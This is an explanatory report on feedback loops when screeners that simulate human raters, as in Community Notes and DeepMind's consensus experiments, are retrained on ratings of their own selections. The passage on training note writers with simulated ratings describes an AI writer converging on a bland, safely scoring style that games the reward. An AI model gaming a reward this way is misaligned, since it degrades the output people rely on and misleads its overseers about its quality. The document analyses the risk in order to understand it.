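# Feedback loops when rater-simulating screeners are retrained on ratings of their own selections

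## How a screener simulates raters, and how retraining closes the loop

A screener is a model that predicts how various human raters would rate a text and decides which texts real people see. Designers use screeners when a system depends on people's judgment but receives far more texts than people have time to judge. The main case is Community Notes, the fact-checking programme of the social network X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and X displays those that find broad approval. Some systems for group deliberation instead handle consensus statements, which are short texts meant to express what a divided group can accept. A candidate is a note or statement that may or may not reach human raters.

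A screener learns from past ratings, and its operator may later retrain it on new ones. If people rate only the candidates that the screener let through, its earlier choices determine which candidates appear in its later training data. If it wrongly rejects one kind of candidate, nobody rates that kind, so the mistake can go unnoticed and no new ratings can correct it. Most of what researchers know about such feedback loops comes from recommender systems, lending and policing. A bank, for example, learns about repayment only from the applicants to whom it lent. How far those findings apply to simulated raters is partly an open question.

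### Why human ratings are scarce

X publishes the Community Notes data, so anyone can measure the shortage of ratings. The June 2025 release contained about 133 million ratings by 1.15 million raters on 1.87 million notes, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025). That is about one rating for every 16,000 possible pairs of rater and note. The ratings are also concentrated on a minority of notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) reports that human-written notes have a mean of 76 raters but a median of 23, and that AI-written notes have a median of 12.

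Community Notes raters are volunteers and may skip any note. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by members of the programme's own team, puts the effective minimum for public display at ten ratings. In June 2026, 54% of the notes still without a verdict had fewer than that. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) estimates how many notes fail only because they have too few ratings. Only about 9% of notes ever appear publicly, and of 529,847 undecided notes that met every other main condition, 33.7% had ratings good enough to pass but too few of them. Waiting rarely helps, because among the older notes in that group, 44.3% received no further rating from an established rater after the first day, and 68.8% received none after the third.

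Language models add to raters' load because they can write notes much faster than volunteers can rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) lists rater overload among the main risks of letting AI systems write notes. In the field test described in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), AI-written notes reached posts later than human-written notes, so they received fewer ratings, which lowered their scores.

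A screener limits how many drafts people have to rate. Suppose a language model drafts 100 notes for one post and each draft needs ten ratings for a verdict. Rating every draft would take 1,000 ratings, but if a screener rejects 99 of them, only ten ratings are needed. X's AI writer already discards drafts based on predicted ratings, and researchers have proposed going further and training language models on simulated ratings. However, nobody learns what people would have thought of the 99 rejected drafts.

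### The bridging score

To predict a verdict, a screener has to predict the quantity on which the verdict depends. In Community Notes that quantity is a bridging score, a measure of approval that is high only when raters who usually disagree both approve. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, introduced the formula under the programme's original name, and it remains the core of the scoring today:

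r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here r_un is the rating that the formula predicts rater u will give note n, on a scale where 0 means not helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 1 helpful. The constant μ measures how readily raters call notes helpful, and i_u measures how lenient rater u is. The rater factor, f_u, estimates from past ratings where the rater stands on the main line of disagreement, and f_n places the note on the same line. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides, so it accounts for the approval expected from shared viewpoint alone. The note intercept, i_n, accounts for the rest of the rating and is the bridging score.

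The algorithm fits whatever single dimension best explains who agrees with whom, without any information about the subject of the disagreement. The dimension's sign is arbitrary. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that multiplying every rater factor and every note factor by −1 changes no prediction, so a positive factor does not by itself mean "left" or "right". In practice, though, the dimension has a lot to do with party politics. In a survey of Twitter users by Wojcik and colleagues, Democrats found the notes the formula selected about three percentage points more helpful than notes from simpler methods, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful.

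All of these numbers come out of one fit to the observed ratings. The fit minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on the size of each estimate:

Σ (observed rating − r_un)² + 0.15·(i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03·(f_u² + f_n²)

The model penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as factors. When viewpoint and helpfulness could both explain a run of good ratings, explaining them by viewpoint therefore incurs a smaller penalty, and the note's intercept reflects only what viewpoint leaves unexplained.

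A small calculation shows the effect. The numbers are invented. Two notes each have ten ratings, eight of them helpful and two not helpful, so a simple vote would rank them equal. Every rater has a factor of either +1 or −1 and the same baseline, μ + i_u = 0.3. A helpful rating therefore lies 0.7 above the baseline, and an unhelpful one lies 0.3 below it. Holding the raters' numbers fixed and minimising the loss for each note, with each penalty counted once, gives these values:

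| | Raters at +1 | Raters at −1 | Helpful share | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 4 helpful, 1 not | 4 helpful, 1 not | 80% | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Note B | 8 helpful | 2 not | 80% | 0.50 | 0.20 |

For note A, raters on the two sides behave alike, so viewpoint explains nothing. The average surplus over the baseline is 0.5, and nearly all of it goes to i_n. For note B, i_n + f_n must be near 0.7 to fit the raters at +1, and i_n − f_n must be near −0.3 to fit the raters at −1, which gives i_n ≈ 0.2 and f_n ≈ 0.5. Wojcik and colleagues set the i_n threshold for display at 0.40 and the threshold for "not helpful" at −0.08, so note A passes and note B stays undecided.

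Unanimous approval from one side helps a note even less. Suppose ten raters at +1 all call a note helpful and nobody at −1 rates it. The ratings then determine only the sum of i_n and f_n, about 0.7. The penalties determine how that sum is split, with f_n getting five times as much as i_n. The note ends up with an intercept of 0.12, lower than note B's.

Scarcity enters the formula too. In the version now running, the intercept penalty weighs more heavily on notes with few ratings. Laprevotte works out that each note in effect begins with about nine imaginary ratings that show no surplus at all:

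i_n = r̄ · k / (k + 8.97)

where k is the number of real ratings and r̄ is their average surplus once leniency and viewpoint are out of the way. With ten ratings and r̄ = 0.5, note A would score only 0.26 under this version. It would need 36 ratings of the same quality to reach 0.40. The platform now also requires the note factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, among other conditions.

### Supernotes, a screener in full

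In *Supernotes*, presented at the ACM Web Conference in April 2025, De, Bakker and colleagues built a complete screener around this kind of data. For 91% of posts with at least one proposed note, no note ever gets enough support to appear, yet many of those posts have several notes that each get something right. A language model therefore combines the existing notes on a post into new ones, called Supernotes, and a model of the raters then chooses among them.

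For each post, the language model writes 100 candidate notes. A neural network then predicts how individual raters would rate each candidate. It takes embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the note's content, the post's content and the rater's rating habits, and outputs a probability for each possible rating. Because the rater is one of the inputs, the same note can get a high probability of "helpful" from one rater and a low one from another, which a model of the average rater could not represent. The system samples a jury of raters, simulates each juror's rating of every candidate, and aggregates the ratings into one helpfulness score per candidate, the counterpart of i_n. It then selects the candidate with the highest score.

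The system simulates each juror's rating by sampling from the predicted probabilities, because always taking the most likely rating would hide differences between candidates. Suppose each of 100 jurors has a 55% chance of finding one candidate helpful and a 95% chance of finding another helpful. Taking the most likely rating would give both candidates 100 approvals, while sampling would give them about 55 and 95. The error would be worse for a contested note. If every juror on one side had a 45% chance of approving, taking the most likely rating would record unanimous opposition from that side, even though the model had predicted a nearly even split. The bridging score depends on such differences between the sides. Sampling adds some noise (with 100 jurors, the first candidate's tally would typically vary by about five either way), but a larger jury reduces it.

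De and colleagues trained the network on 2.1 million historical ratings. It reached an AUC of 0.85, which means that, given a random favourable rating and a random unfavourable one, it assigns the favourable rating the higher prediction 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Precision-at-1, the share of cases in which the note the model ranked first deserved that rank according to the real ratings, was 0.7. These are respectable figures for predicting individual people's reactions to political text, but the model's first choice was still wrong in about three cases out of ten, even on notes similar to those it had learned from.

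For 100 posts, participants compared the winning Supernote with the best existing note and preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. In a follow-up comparing Supernotes with a language model's plain summary of the existing notes, participants preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time. The second comparison is more useful for evaluating a screener because a language model wrote both texts. It suggests that much of the first margin came from fluent synthesis, and that writing many candidates and choosing among them by simulated consensus added a smaller but real improvement. Participants did not see the 99 losing candidates in either comparison, so the results support the claim that the winners were good but don't show how many of the losers were better.

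De and colleagues trained their network once, on ratings of notes that people had written and found on the platform before the screener existed. They did not retrain it on ratings of the Supernotes it selected. Supernotes therefore simulates raters and has every part of a feedback loop except this retraining.

### Four steps make a loop

The missing part is retraining. Write θ_t for the screener's parameters in round t. One retraining round then consists of four steps:

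1. **Generate.** A language model, or a crowd of writers, produces a set of candidates.
2. **Select.** The screener with parameters θ_t predicts a jury's ratings for each candidate, aggregates them into a predicted bridging score, and passes on only the candidates that score highest or clear a threshold.
3. **Rate.** Real people rate the candidates that got through. The rest receive no ratings.
4. **Refit.** The operator adds the new ratings to the training data, or replaces old data with them, and fits the screener again. The result is θ_{t+1}, which makes the selections of the next round.

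The loop depends on the link between the second step and the fourth. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sorted the loops in 24 papers on automated decisions by the part of the system to which a decision feeds back. They call it an "ML model feedback loop" when the decision controls which cases enter the training data, as when a hiring algorithm learns about the skills of only the people it hired. If every case enters the data regardless of the decision, that loop disappears even though retraining continues. The fourth step is therefore harmless in itself. An operator who could get ratings for all 100 drafts could refit the screener every night without this problem, but would not need a screener in the first place.

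Community Notes already refits its scoring formula every hour, over some 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, but this is separate from retraining a screener. The formula weighs ratings that people have given, whereas a screener predicts ratings that nobody has given yet. The two can still interact. A screener that describes its jurors by their rater factors takes those factors from the hourly fit, and if raters see only candidates that a screener chose, their factors will reflect only their reactions to those candidates. If the screener never chooses some unusual kind of note, the factors can't reflect that a rater would disagree with their usual allies about it.

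### Missing ratings and changed ratings

The loop distorts the training data in two ways, which call for different remedies. The first is that the data include ratings only for the candidates the screener let through. Statisticians call this condition selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for items that passed a decision rule. Even if every rating is sincere and accurate, the data are still distorted, because the screener's own predictions determined which candidates went unrated.

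The other distortion is a performative effect, meaning that deploying the screener changes the ratings themselves. Raters who see mostly notes with links to official sources might come to expect a link and mark down a note that lacks one. People who are never shown notes they like might stop rating. Pagan and colleagues describe a parallel in speech recognition, where people with foreign accents get poor service and give up on the product, so the data that could have improved it no longer includes them. For rater simulators, these effects are plausible conjectures that nobody has measured in the systems described here.

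Rating a random sample of rejected candidates would supply the missing data, but it would not restore the opinions raters held before the screener was in use.

Missing ratings can mislead a screener even when tastes are stable. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a simple example. A model has a single parameter, which can range from 0 to B, and it accepts the cases that it scores at zero or more. Every case in the population has a positive outcome. Nine-tenths of the cases have a feature value of −1, and one-tenth have a value of +1. On the complete data, the best setting of the parameter is 0. But any setting above 0 accepts only the cases at +1, and the best fit to those cases alone is B. One round of retraining therefore moves a model that starts above 0 to B, the setting farthest from the best one, even though the population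 has not changed.

The proof concerns classifiers in general, and the experiments simulate lending, so neither measures a rater simulator. The proof's two conditions still apply to a screener, which selects by a cut-off on its own score and learns outcomes only for candidates above that cut-off. TheSIZE of the damage can't be carried over, because the case was built to produce the worst possible gap. A screener that learns from text may also apply some of what it learns about accepted candidates to rejected ones, for better or worse.

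### A running example

A small example makes it possible to follow the loop round by round. Its post, its notes and all of its numbers are invented.

Suppose a widely shared post says that a city has banned gas stoves, when the city has only barred gas connections in new buildings. Candidate notes can correct this with different framings, or ways of making their point. An official-source note links to the ordinance and quotes its scope. A missing-context note says that the post leaves out the exemption for existing homes. A partial-concession note concedes that the city is restricting gas, then says that nobody has to give up a stove.

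Each framing has a true rate of cross-partisan approval, which is the share of its notes that both sides would approve if enough people rated them. The screener has only estimates of these rates, based on its original training data.

| Framing | True rate | Screener's first estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Official source | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Missing context | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Partial concession | 0.70 | 0.45 |

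The estimates for official source and missing context are each off by at most two points. Partial concession is the framing that raters on both sides would like best, but the screener ranks it last, with an estimate 25 points too low. This kind of error could simply have arisen because few volunteers had written such notes and the handful in the training data were clumsy.

Raters' tastes stay fixed in this example, so there is no performative effect, and any harm comes only from missing ratings. In each round, the generator writes candidates with all three framings, the screener sends the ones with the highest estimates to raters, and the operator refits the screener on the ratings. In the first round, raters see only official-source notes. About 60% of these win approval from both sides, close to what the screener predicted. Raters see no partial concessions, so the screener's estimate for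 them stays at 0.45.

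## Where such loops exist or are proposed

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described a complete loop that produced consensus statements rather than fact-checks. It remains the best-documented case of people retraining a screener on ratings of its own selections. X now runs several parts of such a loop on a much larger scale but has published little about retraining. Other groups have proposed loops that nobody has yet fully built.

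### The DeepMind experiment of 2022

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) recruited people in the United Kingdom and put them in groups of four or five. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the speed limit on roads. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, then used the question and the opinions to write 16 candidate statements for each of three sets, which contained three, four and five opinions. The researchers left out some members' opinions without telling the participants, so that their data would cover groups of different sizes. The participants all rated the same six of the 48 candidates, two from each set, and nobody rated the other 42.

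The screener was a reward model, meaning a network that outputs a score for a text. It took the question, one person's written opinion and a candidate, and it predicted how strongly that person would agree. To turn these individual predictions into one score for the group, Bakker and colleagues used a family of formulas from welfare economics:

W_α = [ (1/n) · Σ u_i^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α))

Here u_i is the predicted agreement of person i, n is the number of people, and α sets how strongly the formula penalises inequality between them. W is the plain average at α = 0 and the geometric mean at α = 1, and it approaches the score of the least satisfied person as α grows. In an invented example, one candidate gets scores of 6, 6 and 2 from three people, and another gets 4.5 from all three. The first has the higher average (4.67 to 4.5), but the second has the higher minimum (4.5 to 2). During training,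 the researchers drew values of α at random and passed on two candidates from each set, each ranked first under a different value.

Participants rated the six statements for agreement and quality on seven-point scales. Six agreement ratings give up to 15 pairs, and the researchers trained the reward model to predict which statement in each pair a given person preferred. They went through this cycle twice, with new questions and new people each time, and 1,524 participants supplied the training data.

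No reward model existed at the start of the first cycle, so the researchers generated just two candidates per set of opinions and showed both. The first reward model learned from these unscreened statements and then chose the statements from which the second one learned, so the loop closed only once. Every pair in the second batch consisted of two statements the first model had selected, so these pairs contain no information about how a selected statement compares with one the model ranked fifteenth.

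Bakker and colleagues made several design choices that weakened the loop, most of them for other reasons. The unscreened first batch gave the reward model ratings of ordinary candidates, and these can limit the model's drift while they stay in the training data. Drawing different values of α meant that the selections did not all use the same definition of group approval. It is uncertain how much variety this added, because a separate test found no reliable difference in how much people agreed with statements chosen under different welfare functions.

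They also recruited new participants for every session, so statements from earlier sessions could not shape raters' expectations. This guards against a performative effect but does not address the 42 unrated candidates.

Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned their generator, Chinchilla, on statements with a mean quality rating of at least 6. They ignored the agreement ratings so that the generator would keep writing statements with a range of stances. But they concede that people might use "quality" as a stand-in for agreement, in which case the quality filter would also have removed some unpopular stances.

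The finished system's statements beat those of the merely prompted Chinchilla in more than 70% of comparisons. A control condition that used the same fine-tuned generator, but showed a randomly drawn statement instead of one chosen by the screener, is more relevant to the loop. Participants agreed more with the screened statements, but the gain was modest (a regression coefficient of 0.12, against 0.40 for the step from a prompted to a fine-tuned generator). So after two cycles the screener was still choosing better than chance. People whose opinions the researchers had left out agreed less with the result, by about half a point on the seven-point scale, which suggests the system had not drifted into statements that would please any group. Two cycles are too few to show what would have happened in a longer run.

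### The Habermas Machine

Many of the same researchers later built the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) describes the system and reports experiments with 5,734 participants. A language model again writes candidate statements from a group's opinions, and a reward model predicts each member's response. The main change to the selection step is that a simulated election replaces the welfare formula. The system predicts how each member would rank the candidates and combines the predicted rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule based on head-to-head contests.

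The participants then rank the statements that pass the screen and write critiques of the winner, which the language model uses to draft new statements. This feedback changes the text that one group sees but not the reward model's parameters. The reward model learned from participants' responses before the main experiments, which compared the trained system with human mediators. Those experiments therefore provide evidence about the quality of the system's statements, but not about how its selection criteria shifted during training.

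Critiques give this design information that ratings alone do not. Rating six similar statements only lets people express a preference among them, but in a critique they can ask for something that none of the six contained. A designer who used critiques to retrain the screener could therefore learn a little about candidates that nobody saw.

### Training the writer on simulated ratings

In 2025, Li and colleagues proposed a more ambitious loop for Community Notes, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. Three of the paper's authors worked on the programme at X. As in Supernotes, a model would simulate ratings from different types of users and combine them into an expected bridging score. That score would be the reward for fine-tuning the language model that writes the notes, and people's ratings of the resulting notes would help to improve that model further. The paper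 is a research agenda that reports no experiment and sets no schedule for refitting the reward model.

If a screener only filters drafts and rejects 99 of them, an operator who becomes suspicious can still have people rate some of the rejects. But if its score is used as a training reward, the writer will gradually stop producing the kinds of drafts that score badly. In the gas-stove example, where the screener underrates partial concessions, the writer would learn to write official-source notes instead, and there might soon be no partial concessions left to check.

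Li and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They warn that AI-written notes could converge on a single "optimally inoffensive" style, and that a naive version of their own method would produce this result because the AI writer would quickly find a bland kind of note that scores safely. They suggest also rewarding the writer for novelty, such as an unusual style or a different way of framing a correction, and letting it learn from notes by human authors. They do not work out how large the novelty reward should be. Too small a reward would not prevent convergence, and too large a one would fill raters' queues with notes that are merely odd.

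The same paper proposes a prescreening layer to protect raters from overload. It would steer them towards the posts where a note matters most. For each post, it would group near-identical candidates by meaning and send raters a small, varied selection. Unlike the screeners described so far, it would select candidates for being different from one another rather than for high predicted approval. This could reduce the narrowing that the reward model causes if the groups separate framings and not only topics and wording.

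### What X has built

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in 2025, and its announcement, quoted in Engadget's *X will let AI write Community Notes*, called the community's rating feedback "a powerful feedback loop". Since then, an automated evaluator trained on contributors' past input has screened AI writers for admission. Its main part is a small language model named ClaimOpinion. According to Miller and colleagues, X fine-tuned it to predict the tags that raters attach to notes and each note's final status.

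Any developer of an AI writer can have ClaimOpinion score a note before submitting it. According to X's *Evaluate Community Notes*, the developer sends the draft's text and the post's identifier and gets back a single number. A developer could write fifty drafts, have them all scored and submit only the one with the highest score. Unlike Supernotes, ClaimOpinion predicts the verdict of the crowd as a whole rather than simulating individual raters. This makes it a cruder screener, but it can take the same place in a loop.

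New AI writers must also pass a test based on ClaimOpinion before raters see any of their notes. Of a writer's 50 latest notes, at least 30% must score above the 20th percentile of notes that earned helpful status, and no more than 30% may score below the 5th percentile. Of the 65 accounts that began the process, only five failed these checks, and 32 went on to publish notes.

Selection is much stricter inside the Community Writer, the AI writer that X's own team operates. For each post, it draws up to three candidates from each of two language models, and ClaimOpinion picks the best one from each model. The chosen drafts then go through several filters, which Miller and colleagues call rejectors. One of these, the Helpfulness Rejector, is a version of X's Grok model fine-tuned on Community Notes data to predict whether a note will earn helpful status. It applies stricter thresholds to posts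 for which few users have requested a note. In June 2026, the Community Writer drafted notes for 76,787 posts in its widest feed and submitted notes on 8,981 of them. The drafts for the other 67,806 posts received no ratings. X allowed the writer to submit a second note on a random 10% of posts, but that note had to pass the same filters, so raters still saw none of the rejected drafts.

One filter, the Recent Context Rejector, responds to past ratings without retraining. It is a language model that reads each draft alongside the Community Writer's 100 latest helpful notes and 100 latest failures, with an instruction to reject only drafts that match a specific pattern among the failures. Both lists contain only notes the writer submitted, so a rejected draft cannot appear on either list or serve as evidence that the rejector was wrong.

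The list of failures includes notes that were only predicted to fail. A separate Deletion Model monitors incoming ratings and withdraws notes that it predicts will fail, in some cases after only three ratings. Contributors then no longer see the note, and it counts as a failure in later prompts even if further ratings would have made it a success. But the lists cover only a short period. The Community Writer earned helpful status on about 130 posts a day in June, so its 100 latest successes cover less than a day. If its failures turn over at a similar pace, a framing that the rejector has begun to screen out will soon drop off the list, and the writer may try it again.

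Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026, involve raters more directly. Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* explains that a draft must first pass automated gates that check for spam, estimate accuracy, and reject "stylistically unusual" notes. The style gate does not simulate raters, but it could keep an unfamiliar framing from them just as effectively as a gate that does.

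### Does X retrain the evaluator?

X has released ClaimOpinion's training code but has not said publicly whether it retrains the model on later ratings. Its developer documentation covers the request and the score, and Miller and colleagues give no retraining schedule for any of their models.

There are signs that models do change. Miller and colleagues paused updates to their code and models from June 2 to June 29, 2026, to measure a stable system, which implies that they update them at other times. They also record data on every post that appears in the writer's feeds to train later versions of the model that decides which posts deserve a note. In Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, described Collaborative Notes as a way to make models smarter through "continuous learning from community feedback".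 His statement describes an intention and does not specify which models learn, from which ratings or how often.

If X did refit ClaimOpinion on the ratings from June 2026, the old model would have influenced a large part of the new data. The Community Writer, which uses ClaimOpinion to choose among its drafts, wrote 41% of all notes proposed that month. The loop would still be substantially incomplete, because human contributors can write about any post in any way they like, and no rejector screens their notes before raters see them. If volunteers kept writing partial concessions, X would keep receiving ratings for them, however its own filters scored that framing. The strength of this protection depends on how many people keep writing and whether their notes cover the same posts. Among posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had no note proposed by a human.

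### How fast AI writers have grown

AI writers' share of notes has risen quickly. Soon after the first went live in September 2025, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight accounts were writing 5 to 10% of the notes visible to the public each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception. In June, the Community Writer alone produced 52% of the notes that earned helpful status, while using 22% of contributors' ratings.

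Indicator described the leading accounts as anonymous bots run by a few hobbyists and researchers. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, later wrote in October that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. Who runs the accounts matters more for the feedback loop than how many there are. Independent developers would probably make different mistakes, so a framing that one filtered out might still reach raters through another. Notes from six accounts run by X may all have passed the same rejectors.

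The most detailed outside figures are in the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by a US think tank that covers September 2025 to March 2026:

| | AI-written notes | Human-written notes |
|---|---|---|
| Share that earned public display | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Helpful share of notes that reached a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Ratings used per displayed note | 304 | 908 |

The 24 active AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes in that time, 7.4% of the total, and their monthly output rose from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February. When raters did call an AI-written note unhelpful, their most common reason was that the post needed no note.

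Ratings are scarce, so needing only a third as many per displayed note is a benefit. But the figure doesn't account for the quality of the drafts a screener discards. An operator can improve it by submitting only notes that closely resemble past successes, even if some of the discarded drafts were better. AI writers also choose which posts to write notes on, so some of the gap may reflect easier posts rather than better notes.

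R Street Institute used its figures to argue for two changes that would strengthen the loop. The first is priority routing, which would send raters to notes by writers with a high success rate. The institute estimates that 7,040 AI-written notes lacked only ratings and that 6,193 of them would have earned helpful status if enough people had rated them. This estimate assumes that each writer's notes without a verdict would succeed as often as those with one. That is a strong assumption, since raters may have skipped the notes without a verdict because they were less useful. Priority routing would also make it hard for new writers to build a record, because they would need ratings to qualify for priority.

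The other proposal, from R Street Institute, is to train several AI raters on past human ratings, each representing a different political perspective, and have them sort the queue first so that promising notes reach people sooner. A rater simulator would then control what human raters see across the whole programme, including human-written notes, which now bypass such screening. R Street Institute wants AI ratings to be clearly labelled, carry less weight than human ones and undergo regular quality reviews. It also acknowledges that AI raters without human oversight could introduce biases that "compound over time". It does not say whether the reviews should include notes that the AI raters had ranked low.

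### No long-run measurement

The cases differ most in the fourth step, the refit.

| Case | What selects the candidates | Refit on ratings of its own selections |
|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | Predicted agreement of each group member | Yes, once |
| Habermas Machine | Simulated election among group members | Not during a session |
| Supernotes | Simulated jury | No |
| Li and colleagues (proposal) | Simulated ratings, used as a training reward | Implied, with no schedule |
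| X's Community Writer | Predicted verdict of the crowd | Not public |
| R Street Institute (proposal) | Simulated raters who sort the queue | Not specified |

No published study has followed a rater simulator through many retraining rounds and measured what happens to its criteria and to the candidates it rejects. The DeepMind experiment stopped after two cycles. R Street Institute followed AI writers for seven months and found that the share of their notes that earned public display stayed between 17.5% and 20.2% from October to February, but it could not see their rejected drafts or tell when a developer had changed a model. It leaves for future research the question of whether developers adapt their models to rater feedback. Miller and colleagues can see the drafts, but their figures come from the four weeks in which they had paused all updates.

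## Missing ratings and criteria that confirm themselves

Even if raters' tastes never change, as in the gas-stove example, retraining can go wrong because it corrects a screener's overestimates but not its underestimates. When the screener overrates a framing, it sends candidates that use it to raters, who score them lower than predicted, and the next refit lowers the estimate. When it underrates a framing, raters never see the candidates that would have exposed the mistake, so the estimate stays too low.

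### The gas-stove example, round by round

To run the example, each first estimate needs some evidence behind it. Suppose the original training data contained 50 official-source notes, of which 31 won approval from both sides (0.62), and 50 missing-context notes, of which 27 did (0.54). It contained only 20 partial concessions, of which nine did (0.45). In every round the screener sends raters 20 candidates with whichever framing has the highest estimate, and the operator pools the new results with the old ones. On average, the estimates then move like this:

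| | Official source | Missing context | Partial concession |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 0.620 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| After round 1 | 0.614 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| After round 5 | 0.607 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| After round 20 | 0.602 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| True rate | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The estimate for official-source notes settles at its true value of 0.60, so the screener becomes steadily more accurate about the notes it shows. But it keeps choosing the wrong framing. Of every 100 notes that raters see, 60 win approval from both sides, whereas 70 would if they used partial concessions.

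By contrast, new ratings reduce an overestimate. If 33 of the 50 missing-context notes had happened to succeed, that framing would have started at 0.66 and gone to raters first. Two rounds of ratings would have cut its estimate to 0.61, below the estimate for official source, and the error would have kept shrinking each time the screener selected that framing again.

Chance is very unlikely to move the partial concession to the top of the ranking. In the first round, the official-source estimate would fall below 0.45 only if all 20 notes failed, and missing context, at 0.54, would still rank higher. Bad luck at the start is fairly common when a screener tests many framings. A framing with a true rate of 0.70 will produce nine or fewer successes in 20 notes about 1.7% of the time. A screener that began with 60 framings this good and 20 notes on each would, on average, underrate about one of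 them this badly.

In a self-confirming equilibrium, a concept from game theory, all players respond as well as they can to their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens in play. Beliefs about moves that nobody makes can be wrong, but Levine and Fudenberg (1993) point out in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* that no player ever observes play that contradicts them. The screener in the example is in the same position, although its raters are not playing a game. Official source really does succeed 60% of the time, and choosing it is the best response to an estimate of 0.45 for partial concessions. A self-confirming criterion is a wrong selection rule that never generates data contradicting it.

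### The hot stove effect

Anyone who learns by repeating what has worked will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, illustrated this with a cat that burns itself on a hot stove, then avoids cold stoves too and so never learns that they are harmless. The bias is strongest against risky and novel options, and Denrell and March offered it as an explanation of why people and organisations seem averse to risk and change even when they are not. An unusual framing is vulnerable to the same bias because it has few past examples and their results vary.

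Denrell and March found that slower or less precise adaptation reduces the bias. It also makes a learner more likely to persist with options that really are poor, so an operator who retrains cautiously accepts more of that error in exchange for less bias.

In the gas-stove example, the screener blocks all partial concessions. In real systems, some items of the kind the screener rejects often still reach raters, as happens on Community Notes while volunteers keep writing their own notes. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, shows that the bias remains when a bad first impression reduces sampling rather than ending it. In his example, a learner draws twice from a distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the average of the two is positive, the learner draws ten more times, and if it is negative, only once more. The expected final average is −0.141,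 and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average.

This happens because later draws dilute good first impressions more than bad ones. After a first average of +1, ten more draws bring the expected final average down to 1/6. After a first average of −1, a single extra draw brings it up only to −2/3. Since good and bad first impressions are equally common, the final averages are too low overall. The expected error grows with the variability of the outcomes and is −0.705 when the standard deviation is 5.

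Denrell's bias eventually disappears as samples accumulate, and how long that takes depends on how many arrive each round. Suppose volunteers supply two rated partial concessions per round in the gas-stove example, and the screener learns from them. If 70% of partial concessions succeed, their estimated success rate would overtake that of official-source notes in round 16, after raters had seen 320 official-source notes.

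### One retraining, as far wrong as possible

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes the problem of selective labels using two probabilities. The operator wants P(Y | X), the chance of outcome Y for a case with features X. The training data give P(Y | X, D = 1), the chance of that outcome among cases that somebody let through. If nobody ever lets through a certain kind of case, the second probability doesn't exist for it, and any prediction is an extrapolation. The same gap affects evaluation because the available data come from the decision system that the evaluator hopes to improve, as *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes.

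In the gas-stove example, the neglected estimate stays where it was. Retraining can also make such an estimate worse, as in the counterexample by Valdrighi and colleagues, where every outcome is positive and one refit drives the model's single parameter, θ, to its maximum, B. This follows from the loss function. Each case has a feature x, which is −1 for nine-tenths of cases and +1 for the rest. The model accepts a case if θx is at least 0, and it predicts a positive outcome with probability σ(θx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss for a case is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome.

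1. With outcomes for everyone, the expected loss is 0.9·log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1·log(1 + e^(−θ)). Its slope is σ(θ) − 0.1. Since σ(θ) is at least 0.5 for every allowed θ, the slope is always positive, and the best setting is θ = 0.
2. Any model with θ above 0 gives the cases at −1 a negative score and rejects them. Only the cases at +1 reveal their outcomes.
3. On those cases alone, the expected loss is log(1 + e^(−θ)). It falls all the way as θ rises, so the refit chooses θ = B.

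With B = 5 and a starting value of 1, one round of retraining looks very successful on accepted cases, where the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.007, but the loss over the whole population rises from 1.21 to 4.51. For a rejected case, the predicted chance of a positive outcome drops from 27% to 0.7%, although the true chance is 100%.

The refit makes the model more confident in its rejections but does not change who gets accepted, because every θ above 0 rejects the same nine-tenths. An operator who planned to show raters a few borderline rejects would no longer find any.

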